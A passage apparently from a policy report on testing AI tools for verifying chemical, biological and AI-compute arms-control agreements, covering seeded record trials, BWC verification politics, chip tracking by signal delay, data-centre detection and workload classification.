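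All four projects concern the properties or identification of chemicals. The call for proposals also suggested using open sources to corroborate reports of chemical attacks, but none of the winning projects does this.

### Videos and documents about alleged attacks

A video can help establish where and when something happened and what fell from the sky, but it cannot identify a gas. AI could group clips of the same event, match buildings in the footage to satellite images, or find a flight log among thousands of scanned pages.

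Investigators' conclusions are an imperfect standard for scoring AI systems. In January 2026, the OPCW reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder in Kafr Zeita, Syria, on 1 October 2016, hitting a cave system and injuring 35 people. This standard of proof leaves room for error, so a system that disagrees with the finding is not necessarily wrong. Testers will learn more by scoring smaller facts that they can check independently, such as where a clip was filmed or what type of object it shows. They should also include footage of industrial accidents and ordinary smoke shells, where they know the cause.

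A language model tested on unpublished investigations could not repeat a verdict from its training data. In March 2026 the OPCW was preparing a report on 16 incidents in Syria. A model could assess the evidence in cases like these before publication, while a referee kept its answers from the investigators. Sixteen incidents would be too few to establish an error rate, but they could expose serious weaknesses.

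Even a random check of the documents that the software discards can miss important ones. Suppose the software marks 45,000 of Syria's 50,000 pages as irrelevant. If investigators read 300 of those pages at random and find nothing of value, they can be fairly confident that no more than 1% of the discarded pages matter. But 1% is 450 pages, and one of them might be the order for an attack.

### When one plant makes many products

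A multipurpose plant makes different products in the same equipment. It might make a pesticide ingredient in March and a flame retardant in April, with cleaning in between. A prohibited batch could use much of the same equipment and some of the same raw materials, so it would leave the same kinds of purchase, batch, cleaning, waste and energy records.

Suppose such a plant buys 100 tonnes of a raw material in a year and its records account for 98. The other two tonnes might have gone into a secret batch, a failed batch or a waste tank, or the scales might have been off by 2%. Nuclear inspectors face similar uncertainty in their accounts, but the plants they inspect do not usually change products every few weeks.

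Annual declarations cannot resolve this, because they do not list the unscheduled products a plant makes. The detailed records are at the plant. Inspections of "other" production facilities normally last no more than 24 hours, and the company may protect its trade secrets. An AI system could compare thousands of entries in that time and might find, for example, that the plant cleaned a reactor twice although the log shows no change of product. The system should then suggest a question for the plant manager, and perhaps a place to take a sample, rather than conclude that the plant made weapons.

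### A trial with altered records

A trial could start with 12 multipurpose plants whose owners and governments volunteer. Each plant would provide copies of five years of records, which referees would divide into monthly files, 720 in all. The referees, perhaps former inspectors and process chemists, would alter some of the copies. The trial would not alter the plants' real records or require anyone to make chemicals.

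The altered files should come in three versions:

- In the first, raw material disappears and nothing in the records accounts for it. The system should flag the loss.
- In the second, a similar amount disappears, but a maintenance report elsewhere in the file explains why. The system should find the report and cite it.
- In the third, the file refers to a maintenance report that the referees have removed. The system should answer "unknown" and ask for the report.

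A program that flags every gap would do well on the first version and fail on the other two. With 59 files of each version, the trial could support a claim of a 95% success rate on each if the system made no mistakes. The remaining 543 files would measure false alarms, although files from the same plant are not fully independent. Developers could practise only on records from other plants.

Some inspectors should work with the AI system and others without it, all within the usual 24 hours. The comparison would show whether the system helps them find more altered files or just gives them more to read. The system should run on a computer at the plant with no outside connection. The company could check the output for trade secrets before it left the site, but only after the referees had scored an unedited copy there.

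Volunteers probably keep better records than most companies, and simple alterations may be easier to spot than a real deception. A red team of process chemists should therefore study the software and then alter several documents in a file so that they agree with one another. The OPCW should keep the details of any successful deception secret. If the red team usually succeeds, inspectors could not clear a plant because its records look clean, and would have to rely on samples and what they see in the plant.

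## Biological weapons and laboratories

A chemical plant that secretly makes a weapon is making something other than its declared product, but a biological weapons program can grow the same organism as a legitimate laboratory. A team developing an anthrax vaccine has to grow anthrax bacteria and test whether vaccinated animals survive exposure to them. A weapons team could do much of the same work with the same equipment. The two teams differ partly in how much bacteria they grow and partly in why they grow it.

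The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relies on what specialists call the general purpose criterion. The treaty bans everything relevant to it unless the holder has a permitted purpose and keeps only types and quantities that fit that purpose, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The rule also covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. An inspector who finds a freezer full of anthrax still has to ask why it is there. Software can compare the quantity with the stated purpose, but it cannot observe the actual purpose.

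Biology is therefore among the hardest places to try AI verification. It is also the most prominent, because a US president proposed it.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975 with no system for checking compliance. In 1992 and 1993 government experts studied 21 possible measures, from satellite images to on-site sampling. They concluded that no single measure would be enough, though some combinations could help. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The US government argued that the protocol would not detect violations and would expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and drug companies.

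Governments still disagree about what verification would mean. Some insist that every measure be legally binding, while others would accept some that are not. In February 2026 the United States proposed that future talks on verification focus on Articles I and II of the Biological Weapons Convention, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many delegations wanted wider coverage, and some wanted to include Article X, on peaceful cooperation. Nobody can score an AI system on verification until the parties agree on what counts as a violation.

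In *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, Revill (2024) noted that open-source research and microbial forensics may now offer methods that negotiators lacked around 2000. He also saw a gap between what is technically possible and the views of the treaty's members.

### The American proposal

In his UN speech on 23 September 2025, President Trump promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The promise was a surprise after 25 years of American reluctance. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant".

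The passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and no fact sheet or plan accompanied it, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026). Jean Pascal Zanders, the disarmament researcher who wrote the article, has followed the convention's meetings for 29 years. He expected the United States to submit a concept note or working paper by the December meetings in Geneva, but it submitted neither.

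It held a lunchtime side event on 15 December instead. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), promised answers to questions as basic as "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, listed several possible uses:

- helping states to compile and improve their annual reports;
- flagging potentially problematic research;
- monitoring supply chains;
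- detecting and investigating biological incidents, including who was responsible;
- screening orders for synthetic DNA.

He said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not mention AI when he discussed verification in his closing paragraph. Someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how to make sure AI would work for verification, and the speakers sidestepped the question. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) treats DiNanno's attendance as a sign of serious political attention, but notes that many aspects remained unresolved.

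No technical plan appears to have followed in 2026. Daily accounts of the February and August sessions of the convention's working group record American statements on the scope of verification and whether it should be legally binding, but none on an AI system. By the end of August, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The draft would set up a new group on compliance and verification, which the 2027 review conference would have to approve.

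The working group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week.

Supporters welcomed the speech mainly for the attention it brought. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, called the use of advanced technology to strengthen the convention "a promising step". Lucas Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, accepts that AI will not solve verification but argues that diplomats should treat the speech as a political opening. An administration that distrusts multilateral bodies but wants to export American AI might pay for tools that help poorer countries with biomedical research and treaty reports. Fluegel warned that the opening would close unless other states responded quickly, and the 2026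 sessions suggest that, for AI, it has largely closed.

Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, argues that states must define the objectives of verification before choosing tools. She cites a study by VERTIC and King's College London, which concluded that no single measure can ensure compliance. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), add that the Biological Weapons Convention has no body or agreed procedure for assessing or contesting an AI system's output. Introducing such a system could therefore deepen disputes instead of settling them.

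The sceptics have the stronger case on verification, and Fluegel hardly disputes it. He argues instead for using AI in the convention's routine work. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that states have not agreed to, but could improve how they collect and compare information. Governments can test this more modest claim without waiting for a treaty.

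### Too few known programmes

The most direct test would be to see whether an AI system could find a secret weapons programme. But the best-documented state programmes since 1975 are the Soviet, Iraqi and South African ones, which provide only three test cases. Finding all three would support a detection probability of at least 37%, and finding two would support a minimum of only about 14%.

Even these figures depend on the next programme resembling the last three. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, whereas a modern one might fit in a single building. Defectors supplied much of the evidence against the Soviet programme, but software that searches records may not have such evidence. A language model's training data will also include accounts of all three programmes.

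Past cases are more useful for examining how a system reasons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk. A study published in 1994 identified at least 66 deaths, while New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* puts the toll above 100. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible for years. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. Researchers who visited the city soon afterwards mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

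Testers could give a system only the evidence available in 1980, with names and places changed. The system should not rule out either explanation, and it should request information on where the victims were when they fell ill.

### Checking annual reports

Since 1987 the convention's members have exchanged annual reports known as confidence-building measures. These cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. Participation is voluntary and patchy. Smith and colleagues cite figures from mid-2025 showing that, of 189 member states, 60 had reported every year since 2020 and another 76 at least once, while 35 had never reported.

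The reviewed studies attribute the gaps in reporting mostly to a lack of staff and continuity, and less to political resistance. Software that treated a missing report as suspicious would therefore mainly flag understaffed governments.

Smith and colleagues found in March 2026 that states had not yet used AI for reporting under the convention. They suggest that a language model could turn scanned forms, electronic templates and free text into a consistent dataset. It could then flag a laboratory whose details changed without explanation, or a law that does not match the regulation cited in a report. They mainly expect governments to use it to check their own reports before sending them. This is a good place to start, because an error would waste some of an official's time but would not lead to an accusation against anyone.

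A trial could replay old reports with errors added to copies of them. If the 60 regular reporters each supplied six years of reports, testers would have 300 pairs of successive reports. They could alter one report in each of 59 pairs and leave the other 241 alone. As in other seeded tests, they should look into unexpected flags before scoring them. The pairs should include changes that are hard to judge:

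| Change between two reports | Correct response |
|---|---|
| A laboratory disappears without explanation | Ask what happened to it |
| A laboratory has a new name, which another form explains | Match the two names and raise no query |
| A laboratory's floor area grows tenfold, but its staff and budget do not | Ask whether the figure is a typing error |
| A page is missing from the scan | Answer "unknown" and ask for the page |

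If the system raised needless queries on 12 of the 241 unaltered pairs, its false alarm rate would be about 5%. With 136 states reporting, that would mean about seven needless queries a year, which even a very small office could handle.

A good test result would justify using the system only for clerical checks, because comparing a state's reports with one another will not reveal a laboratory that the state leaves out of every report. The Soviet Union submitted reports in the late 1980s while running a secret biological weapons programme.

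### Watching laboratory records

Modern laboratories keep time-stamped records of who entered which room, what left the freezer, which reagents staff used and how the equipment performed. Smith and colleagues describe how machine learning could flag unusual activity in these records, such as a series of unexpected sample withdrawals or reagent use that does not fit the approved protocol. Drug manufacturers already use similar methods to monitor production. Laboratory software companies also advertise AI features, but Smith and colleagues treat this as evidence of where the market is heading, not of how many laboratories use them.

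Chance alone will produce many false alarms. Suppose a laboratory makes 50,000 entries a year and the software flags any that lie more than three standard deviations above or below the mean. If the entries follow a bell curve, the software will flag about 135 even when nothing is wrong. An outbreak would add more, because staff would work at night and take out samples they rarely touch.

Software that learns what is normal from a laboratory's own past will treat prohibited work as normal if that work has gone on there from the beginning. It is therefore better suited to catching a change, such as an employee who starts to remove samples, than to judging a laboratory run by a state programme.

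Staff might also falsify the records. Smith and colleagues discuss distributed ledgers, shared databases in which any later change leaves a trace. These would make it harder to rewrite a freezer log before an inspection, but they cannot show that the original entry was true.

Governments can arrange trial visits without a verification treaty. In 2013 France invited foreign experts to review how it carried out the convention. Germany opened a military biodefence laboratory to a similar visit in 2016. In 2018 Georgia hosted one at a laboratory in Tbilisi that Russia had accused of weapons work. None of these visits were meant to test AI, but the format would suit an AI trial.

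Ten volunteer laboratories could each provide copies of their records. They should first remove patients' details and anything that would help someone misuse a pathogen. Referees could then insert six fictional events into each set, such as an undeclared project that appears in the access logs and waste records but not in the list of approved work. Visitors with and without AI would have the same amount of time to examine the records, interview staff and compare the stated projects with the rooms and equipment.

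Events in the same laboratory are not fully independent. If the correlation between their results is 0.3, the 60 events provide about as much information as 24 independent ones. Finding all 60 would then support a detection probability of at least 88%, compared with at least 95% if the events were independent.

The referees should also test how the system assesses the purpose of experiments. They could take files that fully explain the experiments and delete the explanations from copies. The correct answer for these copies is again "unknown". The referees should then run every file again with a friendly country's name replaced by a rival's. If the conclusion changes, the system is relying on the country's reputation instead of the laboratory's records.

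Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026) argue in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* that AI cannot replace human judgement in decisions about compliance. If referees secretly added a few wrong flags to the AI system's output, trial visits would show whether reviewers exercise that judgement.

### Searching papers and purchases

The party under examination supplies the reports and records, so scientific papers, patents, job advertisements and trade data can help show whether a state has left something out. An AI system could look for institutes that publish on dangerous pathogens but do not appear in the state's report, or for purchases that exceed any plausible civilian need.

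Iraq is the best-known example of the second kind. In the 1990s UN inspectors learned from suppliers that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, in a single year. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of the medium, and in 1995 it admitted running an offensive programme.

Once the inspectors had the suppliers' records, they could spot a discrepancy that large without advanced software. The same purchase might attract little notice today in a country with a big vaccine industry. Smith and colleagues also caution that preprints, social media posts and genetic databases are incomplete and easy to misread out of context. Their paper covers AI for classifying biological goods for export too, but that is a job for licensing authorities.

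Testers could try a search system on countries that have declared their high-containment laboratories. They would withhold the declarations from the system, ask it to find the laboratories from papers and purchases, and check its results against the declarations. They should include recently opened laboratories, which a language model is less likely to have memorised, and ask the country's government about any institute the system names that was not declared.

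Only about 50 laboratories worldwide operated at the highest level of containment in 2023. Finding all 50 would support a detection probability of 94%, but only for laboratories that operate openly. A weapons programme would avoid publishing and might buy through intermediaries. Testers can approximate this concealment by removing an institute's own papers and leaving only indirect traces, such as a supplier's shipment or a former employee's CV. The drop in performance would show how heavily the system relies on laboratories operating openly.

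### Tracing engineered DNA

If investigators find an engineered organism after an outbreak or an accident, they will want to know who designed it. Genetic engineers tend to reuse the same components and ways of joining them, which leaves patterns in the DNA. An attribution program is trained to recognise these patterns in sequences whose designers are known, then ranks laboratories by how likely they are to have produced a new sequence.

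The largest public test of this idea was the Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge, which the non-profit altLabs ran in 2020 with $60,000 in prizes. It used about 80,000 plasmids, small rings of DNA that scientists had deposited with the repository Addgene. Entrants trained their programs on about 63,000 of these, labelled with the laboratories' names. For each of the rest, they had to rank 1,314 possible answers, including an "unknown" category covering all laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids in the collection.

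The main score was the share of cases in which a program's top ten guesses included the right answer. The winning team scored about 95%, compared with 85% for the best earlier program, and its first choice was right about 82% of the time. A standard tool that looks for similar sequences scored about 75%.

This was real progress on a well-defined task, but investigators would face a different one. Scientists had openly given their plasmids to Addgene, which a secret weapons laboratory would not do. If there is a 50% chance that the real designer's laboratory is in the training data, a program with 95% top-ten accuracy would list the right laboratory in only 47.5% of cases. In the other cases, it might still list ten innocent laboratories.

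The competition's "unknown" category deals with only part of this problem, because the programs saw examples of that category during training. Ruling laboratories out is also difficult. Even the best entries had to list more than 200 candidates to include the right one 99% of the time. Plasmids are much shorter than a bacterial genome, in which an engineer might have changed only a few short stretches.

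In a blind trial, volunteer laboratories would submit harmless, unpublished plasmids, and a referee would remove the names. One group of plasmids should come from laboratories in the training data. With 400 plasmids, each from a different laboratory, testers could measure an accuracy of around 82% to within about four percentage points.

A second group of test cases should come from laboratories absent from the training data, so that the correct answer is "unknown". Testers would set in advance how confident the program must be to name a laboratory. If it named none in 299 cases, each from a different absent laboratory, that would support a false accusation rate of at most 1%. The hundreds of small laboratories in the competition's catch-all category could supply much of this group if developers retrained their programs without data from those laboratories.

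A third group should come from designers who try to hide their habits. CNTR Monitor, a German publication on arms control technology, warns that attribution may become less effective if designers change their choices to avoid detection. Some might also plant evidence by imitating another laboratory. Volunteers could try both with harmless plasmids, and testers should report the results separately.

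Even a correct match would identify only the person who designed the DNA. Laboratories share plasmids, and Addgene exists to distribute them, so someone who never met the designer could have released the organism. Investigators would still need shipping records, samples and witnesses to connect the two people.

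## AI chips and data centres

Advanced AI chips come from a small number of factories. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of these chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. States that agreed to limit AI training could therefore check each other's compliance by tracking computing power. They would have to check four claims, and AI would help much more with some than with others.

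| Claim | Main evidence | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| A party has the number of chips it declares | Factory and sales records, counts on site | Match messy records |
| The chips are where the owner says they are | Signal delays, visits, video | Very little |
| The party has no undeclared data centres | Satellite images, electricity data, suppliers' records | Search images and documents |
| Declared chips do only what the operator says | Power and network measurements, repeated calculations | Classify the work |

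### Counting chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes that inspectors track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. The chips would need identifiers that are hard to copy, or someone cheating could give two chips the same serial number.

Accounting for chips resembles accounting for material at a nuclear plant, but without the measurement errors. If a company has received 20,000 chips, scrapped 400 and sold 600, it should have exactly 19,000 left.

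Inspectors can detect a diversion of chips by checking a random sample, which does not require AI. Suppose a state has a million chips, and the smallest diversion that matters is 5,000, or 0.5%. If that many are missing and inspectors ask to see 598 chips, chosen at random by serial number, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. The owner must produce each chip before anyone could bring it back from somewhere else.

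The serial numbers should come from the factory's list, because an owner who is hiding chips will leave them off its own list. The factory's list is harder to get when a state makes its own chips. A factory may also be wrong about who its customer is. FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for chip tracking, notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is under investigation after some of its chips were found in a Huawei processor.

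An ordinary database can match clean serial numbers. AI is more useful for reading scanned invoices, shipping papers in several languages and repair records. If 5% of a company's 20,000 chips fail each year, 1,000 leave the racks for repair or scrap. The company could easily hide a sale by falsely recording the chips as scrapped.

Testers can replay some real diversions from smuggling cases. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. At $30,000 each, a typical price for Nvidia's H100, that would buy more than 80,000 chips. Prosecutors are also looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped to smuggle chips to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen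 Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Testers should wait until such cases are resolved before using them as ground truth.

### Locating chips by signal delay

A chip can help to prove its own location. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, while the server times the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so

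Maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request and the signal travels through fibre, the chip is within about 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. A cheat can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Because a cheat could replace fibre with radio links, a strict limit should use the speed of light in air, 300 km per millisecond, which would put the chip within 1,500 km.

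Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore. China's Hainan island is nearly 2,000 km away, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be there, even with a radio link. A reply after 30 milliseconds is ambiguous, because a busy network could delay a nearby chip's reply that long. The server should therefore query the chip many times and use the fastest reply. This method is less useful near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a two-millisecond reply to a server there would not show which side of the border the chip was on.

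The method locates the secret key rather than the chip itself. Scher and Thiergart identify this as the main security problem, because anyone who extracts the key can have another computer answer from the approved location. Chips in a warehouse or a shipping crate do not answer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) suggests using signal delays as a first check and following up anomalies by video or in person. Site visits are effective but expensive. Video tours cost less, but a cheat could stage them or generate the footage with AI. AI may therefore be more useful to cheats than to inspectors in location checks.

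A referee could test the method by installing chips at undisclosed sites in several countries, including some near borders and some on slow networks. The red team should receive a working key from one of the chips, to test whether anything else in the system would reveal that a key had been stolen.

### Tracking tools and the law

Delay checks already work on existing hardware. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions demonstrations on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026), Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025, which uses signal delays and server data to assess the location of GPUs.

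On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States. It said the tool covered more than 100,000 chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, so 100,000 is a small share of the total. The announcement gives no detection probability or false alarm rate.

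The US Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but its representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the bill, that the company could implement the rules. Foster said that they never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Fleet Intelligence is in use on so many chips that "infeasible" is hard to defend, but "untested" is still a fair description because no one has published results of tests against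 a determined cheat.

A defence bill released on 8 December 2026 would require businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The next day, The Business Times reported that Congress was on course to pass the chip measures within days.

The requirement might not involve signal delays. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists them as one option alongside periodic audits and certificates from a company headquartered in the United States. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that any one option would be enough under the March 2026 version, and that "periodic" inspections need not be random. An owner who knows the date of a count can borrow chips to replace missing ones. The March version also gave the Commerce Department up to a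 year to impose the requirement.

The department could learn much more by collecting signal delays and making surprise visits for the same random sample of chips. It could then use the findings from the visits to measure the error rates of the signal-delay method. Avellar argues that export controls could be used to try out methods for later agreements on AI. But smugglers are a weaker test than a government, which has more money and skill for extracting keys and can control what inspectors see.

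### Searching for undeclared data centres

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or about twice that with its share of the server and cooling. A data centre with 10,000 of them needs around 15 megawatts, enough for 12,000 American homes. Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat, so satellite images may show rows of cooling units, as well as backup generators and a substation. AI could do much of the checking for such sites. Image-recognition software could search a whole country for them, while a language model looked through planning papers, job advertisements and suppliers' records.

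Cryptocurrency mines and ordinary cloud data centres look much like AI data centres from above. If software examines 20,000 large buildings with a false alarm rate of 1%, it will produce about 200 false leads. Electricity data could rule out some of them, though a state might falsify its grid records or place a secret data centre beside an aluminium smelter, where 15 extra megawatts would hardly show.

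*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, because a state could build data centres underground or even underwater. It adds that hiding a site can create other risks for the state. For example, few companies have experience with underwater data centres, and their employees might reveal the site.

Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on chips instead of buildings, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. If a state divided 10,000 chips among twenty buildings, each building would need only about 750 kilowatts, no more than a large office block uses. Image searches are therefore least likely to find the sites that a careful cheat would choose.

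### Working out what chips are doing

A known data centre may still be training a forbidden model. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results and start again, which gives their power use a regular rhythm. When chips answer users' questions, their power use follows demand, which often falls at night, and they send little more than text out of the data centre. An AI classifier could learn to recognise these patterns in power and network measurements.

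Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a state tries to deceive the classifier. It would be easier if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples from the same machines. A cheat could run pointless calculations to fill the gaps in the power pattern. Honest operators may smooth their power use too, because sudden swings strain the grid.

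Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from how well they score, which makes much of its training resemble answering users. Even a correct label such as "training" does not show what the model is learning. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes classification as too coarse to verify most rules by itself.

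A second approach is to check whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for these only to within 5%, as many as 360,000 chip-hours, equivalent to 500 chips running all month, could be missing without raising an alarm. With the same margin of error, the work of 5,000 chips could go undetected at a data centre with 100,000, a problem inspectors also face at large plutonium plants.

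Inspectors also need to know that the declared jobs are real. They can pick random segments of a training run, repeat them on trusted machines and compare the results. If 5% of the segments are fake, checking 59 gives a 95% chance of including at least one fake. Even a genuine segment may not match exactly when repeated, because of rounding differences, so inspectors have to allow some tolerance. A cheat may try to construct fake results that fall within that tolerance. The comparison is mostly ordinary calculation, and AI is what the inspectors are checking.

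Scher and Thiergart favour a physical restriction that would reduce the need for a classifier. A group of 128 chips, for example, would have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could easily carry text but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than five hours at 10 megabytes per second. A training run may need many thousands of exchanges. Developers are finding ways to exchange less data, so the limit would need regular revision.

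### Six layers, and what is ready now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines these methods with human sources in six layers:

1. security features inside AI chips, which record what the chips ran;
2. network taps, which copy some of the data passing between chips;
3. sensors that measure power use and similar signals, combined with repeated calculations on trusted machines;
4. whistleblower programmes;
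5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence.

Each layer could in principle verify an agreement without the others. The three that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini, so a secret project to build a similar model would have many potential whistleblowers. There may be fewer as AI does more of the research.

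It will probably be possible to get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD processors' security features, which are similar to those the first layer would need. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws in chips they have already sold. Taps and sensors are easier to add to existing data centres, but covering every chip could take millions of devices.

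An Oxford report led by Ben Harack, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), also argues that states could verify many agreements without speculative technological advances. It suggests, for example, physically isolating volunteer auditors so that they can examine sensitive work without carrying secrets out. Scher and Thiergart agree that inspections could begin immediately, but most of the technical methods they review need years of research.

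The layers are less independent in practice than in theory, because a government that controls the building, the employees and the electricity supply could interfere with several at once. But interfering with several would require more people, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

AI agents could eventually act as auditors, designing new tests as they went along. The parties could erase the agents' memories afterwards, which is impossible with human inspectors. But the parties would then be relying on a conclusion without being able to examine how the agents reached it.

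### Two pilots

Engineers have begun testing some of these methods on real hardware. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering company Amodo, describes two projects under way in 2026. In one, Amodo is building a system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It combines network taps with DiFR, a method for checking whether a model's outputs agree with those of a trusted rerun.

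Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates a testbed with H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is a good arrangement because the company does not choose the tests for its own methods. Amodo reports no results from either project, so the projects show only that the equipment exists. Success on a few racks would also not show whether the methods work in a data centre with thousands of chips, where parts fail daily and many customers share the machines.

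### Does compute make a good test task?

Computing power is an unusually convenient area in which to test AI for verification. Researchers can run a known job whenever they like, record everything the machines do, and repeat it hundreds of times without endangering anyone. Seismologists, by contrast, have only six declared nuclear tests from this century to study. The largest data centres are also hard to conceal, and their owners know exactly what is inside.

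However, the results may go out of date quickly. A classifier trained on one generation of chips may fail on the next, which could arrive before the trial ends. An inspector also cannot learn much from the equipment alone, because the same machines can do both lawful and restricted work. For example, a data centre might design medicines and later train a forbidden model on the same chips.

Trade secrets are a harder obstacle to overcome. Daley's argument that better analysis exposes more secrets applies to power measurements. Readings taken every millisecond might distinguish training from ordinary use, but they would also expose more of a laboratory's secrets than readings taken every 15 minutes.

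Testers can measure this tradeoff by giving the same readings to the classifier and to a team playing a rival's intelligence service, which would try to estimate the model's size and the number of failed runs. Repeating this with coarser readings would show whether any level of detail lets the classifier catch enough violations while revealing little else. If none does, the parties would have to process the readings inside equipment that keeps them confidential, or accept a weaker check.

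### Blind jobs, hidden sites and altered inventories

In a blind test of workload classification, a referee would run known jobs on racks fitted with power meters and network taps. The AI system would receive the measurements but not the code. A red team would disguise forbidden training in three ways, with 59 jobs for each, and the referee would add 299 permitted jobs. The permitted jobs should include some that closely resemble forbidden training, such as scientific simulations and permitted training of small models. At an hour per job, one rack could complete all 476 in about 20 days.

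The jobs need to differ, and the test should include at least one chip generation for which the developers have no training examples. The referee should record how much each disguise slows the work. If hiding a three-month training run makes it take nine months, the classifier is of some use even when it misses the run, because inspectors and whistleblowers have six more months to discover it. A few longer runs in a full-sized data centre should follow, to check whether the results from the racks hold there.

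The search for hidden sites could take place in countries whose electricity companies and data-centre owners agree to help. An examiner would keep a list of confirmed sites, favouring recent ones that have received no publicity. The system would search images and records from before each site opened, and would have to find the site by an agreed deadline. The examiner should score converted factories and small sites separately from large new buildings, and include cryptocurrency mines among the innocent cases. The list needs 59 sites of each kind, which should not be near-copies by the same builder. The owners of these sites were not trying to hide them, so the examiner should then withhold obvious clues, such as planning papers and job advertisements, and measure how far detection falls.

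For the inventory check, volunteer companies would supply copies of their chip records, and referees would plant discrepancies. For example, one serial number might appear in two countries, a chip might vanish after a repair, or a chip listed as scrapped might still respond to signals. As in the chemical plant records trial, some discrepancies should have an innocent explanation and others should be impossible to resolve from the files. Referees should also remove some real chips from the racks, with the owner's consent, to test whether inspectors notice missing chips when the paperwork is perfect. A simple database program should be tested in the same way, because an agency has no reason to use AI for this job if the simpler program does just as well.

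## Export licences and controlled goods

Advanced chips are one of thousands of products that companies may need permission to export. Governments keep lists of controlled military and dual-use goods, and many of the dual-use goods are ordinary. The UK government gives aluminium alloys, bearings and lasers as examples. An exporter may claim that its product is not on the list, or that it is listed but will go to a harmless buyer. A licensing office has to check such claims, usually from documents alone.

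### From the control list to the delivery

Most entries on a control list name a kind of product and set technical thresholds, often followed by exceptions. More general exemptions usually cover basic scientific research and information in the public domain, according to SIPRI. "Catch-all" controls, by contrast, can require a licence for an unlisted item if it is destined for a weapons programme.

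The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US controls on dual-use goods, requires a licence depending on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. Most American commercial exports do not need one.

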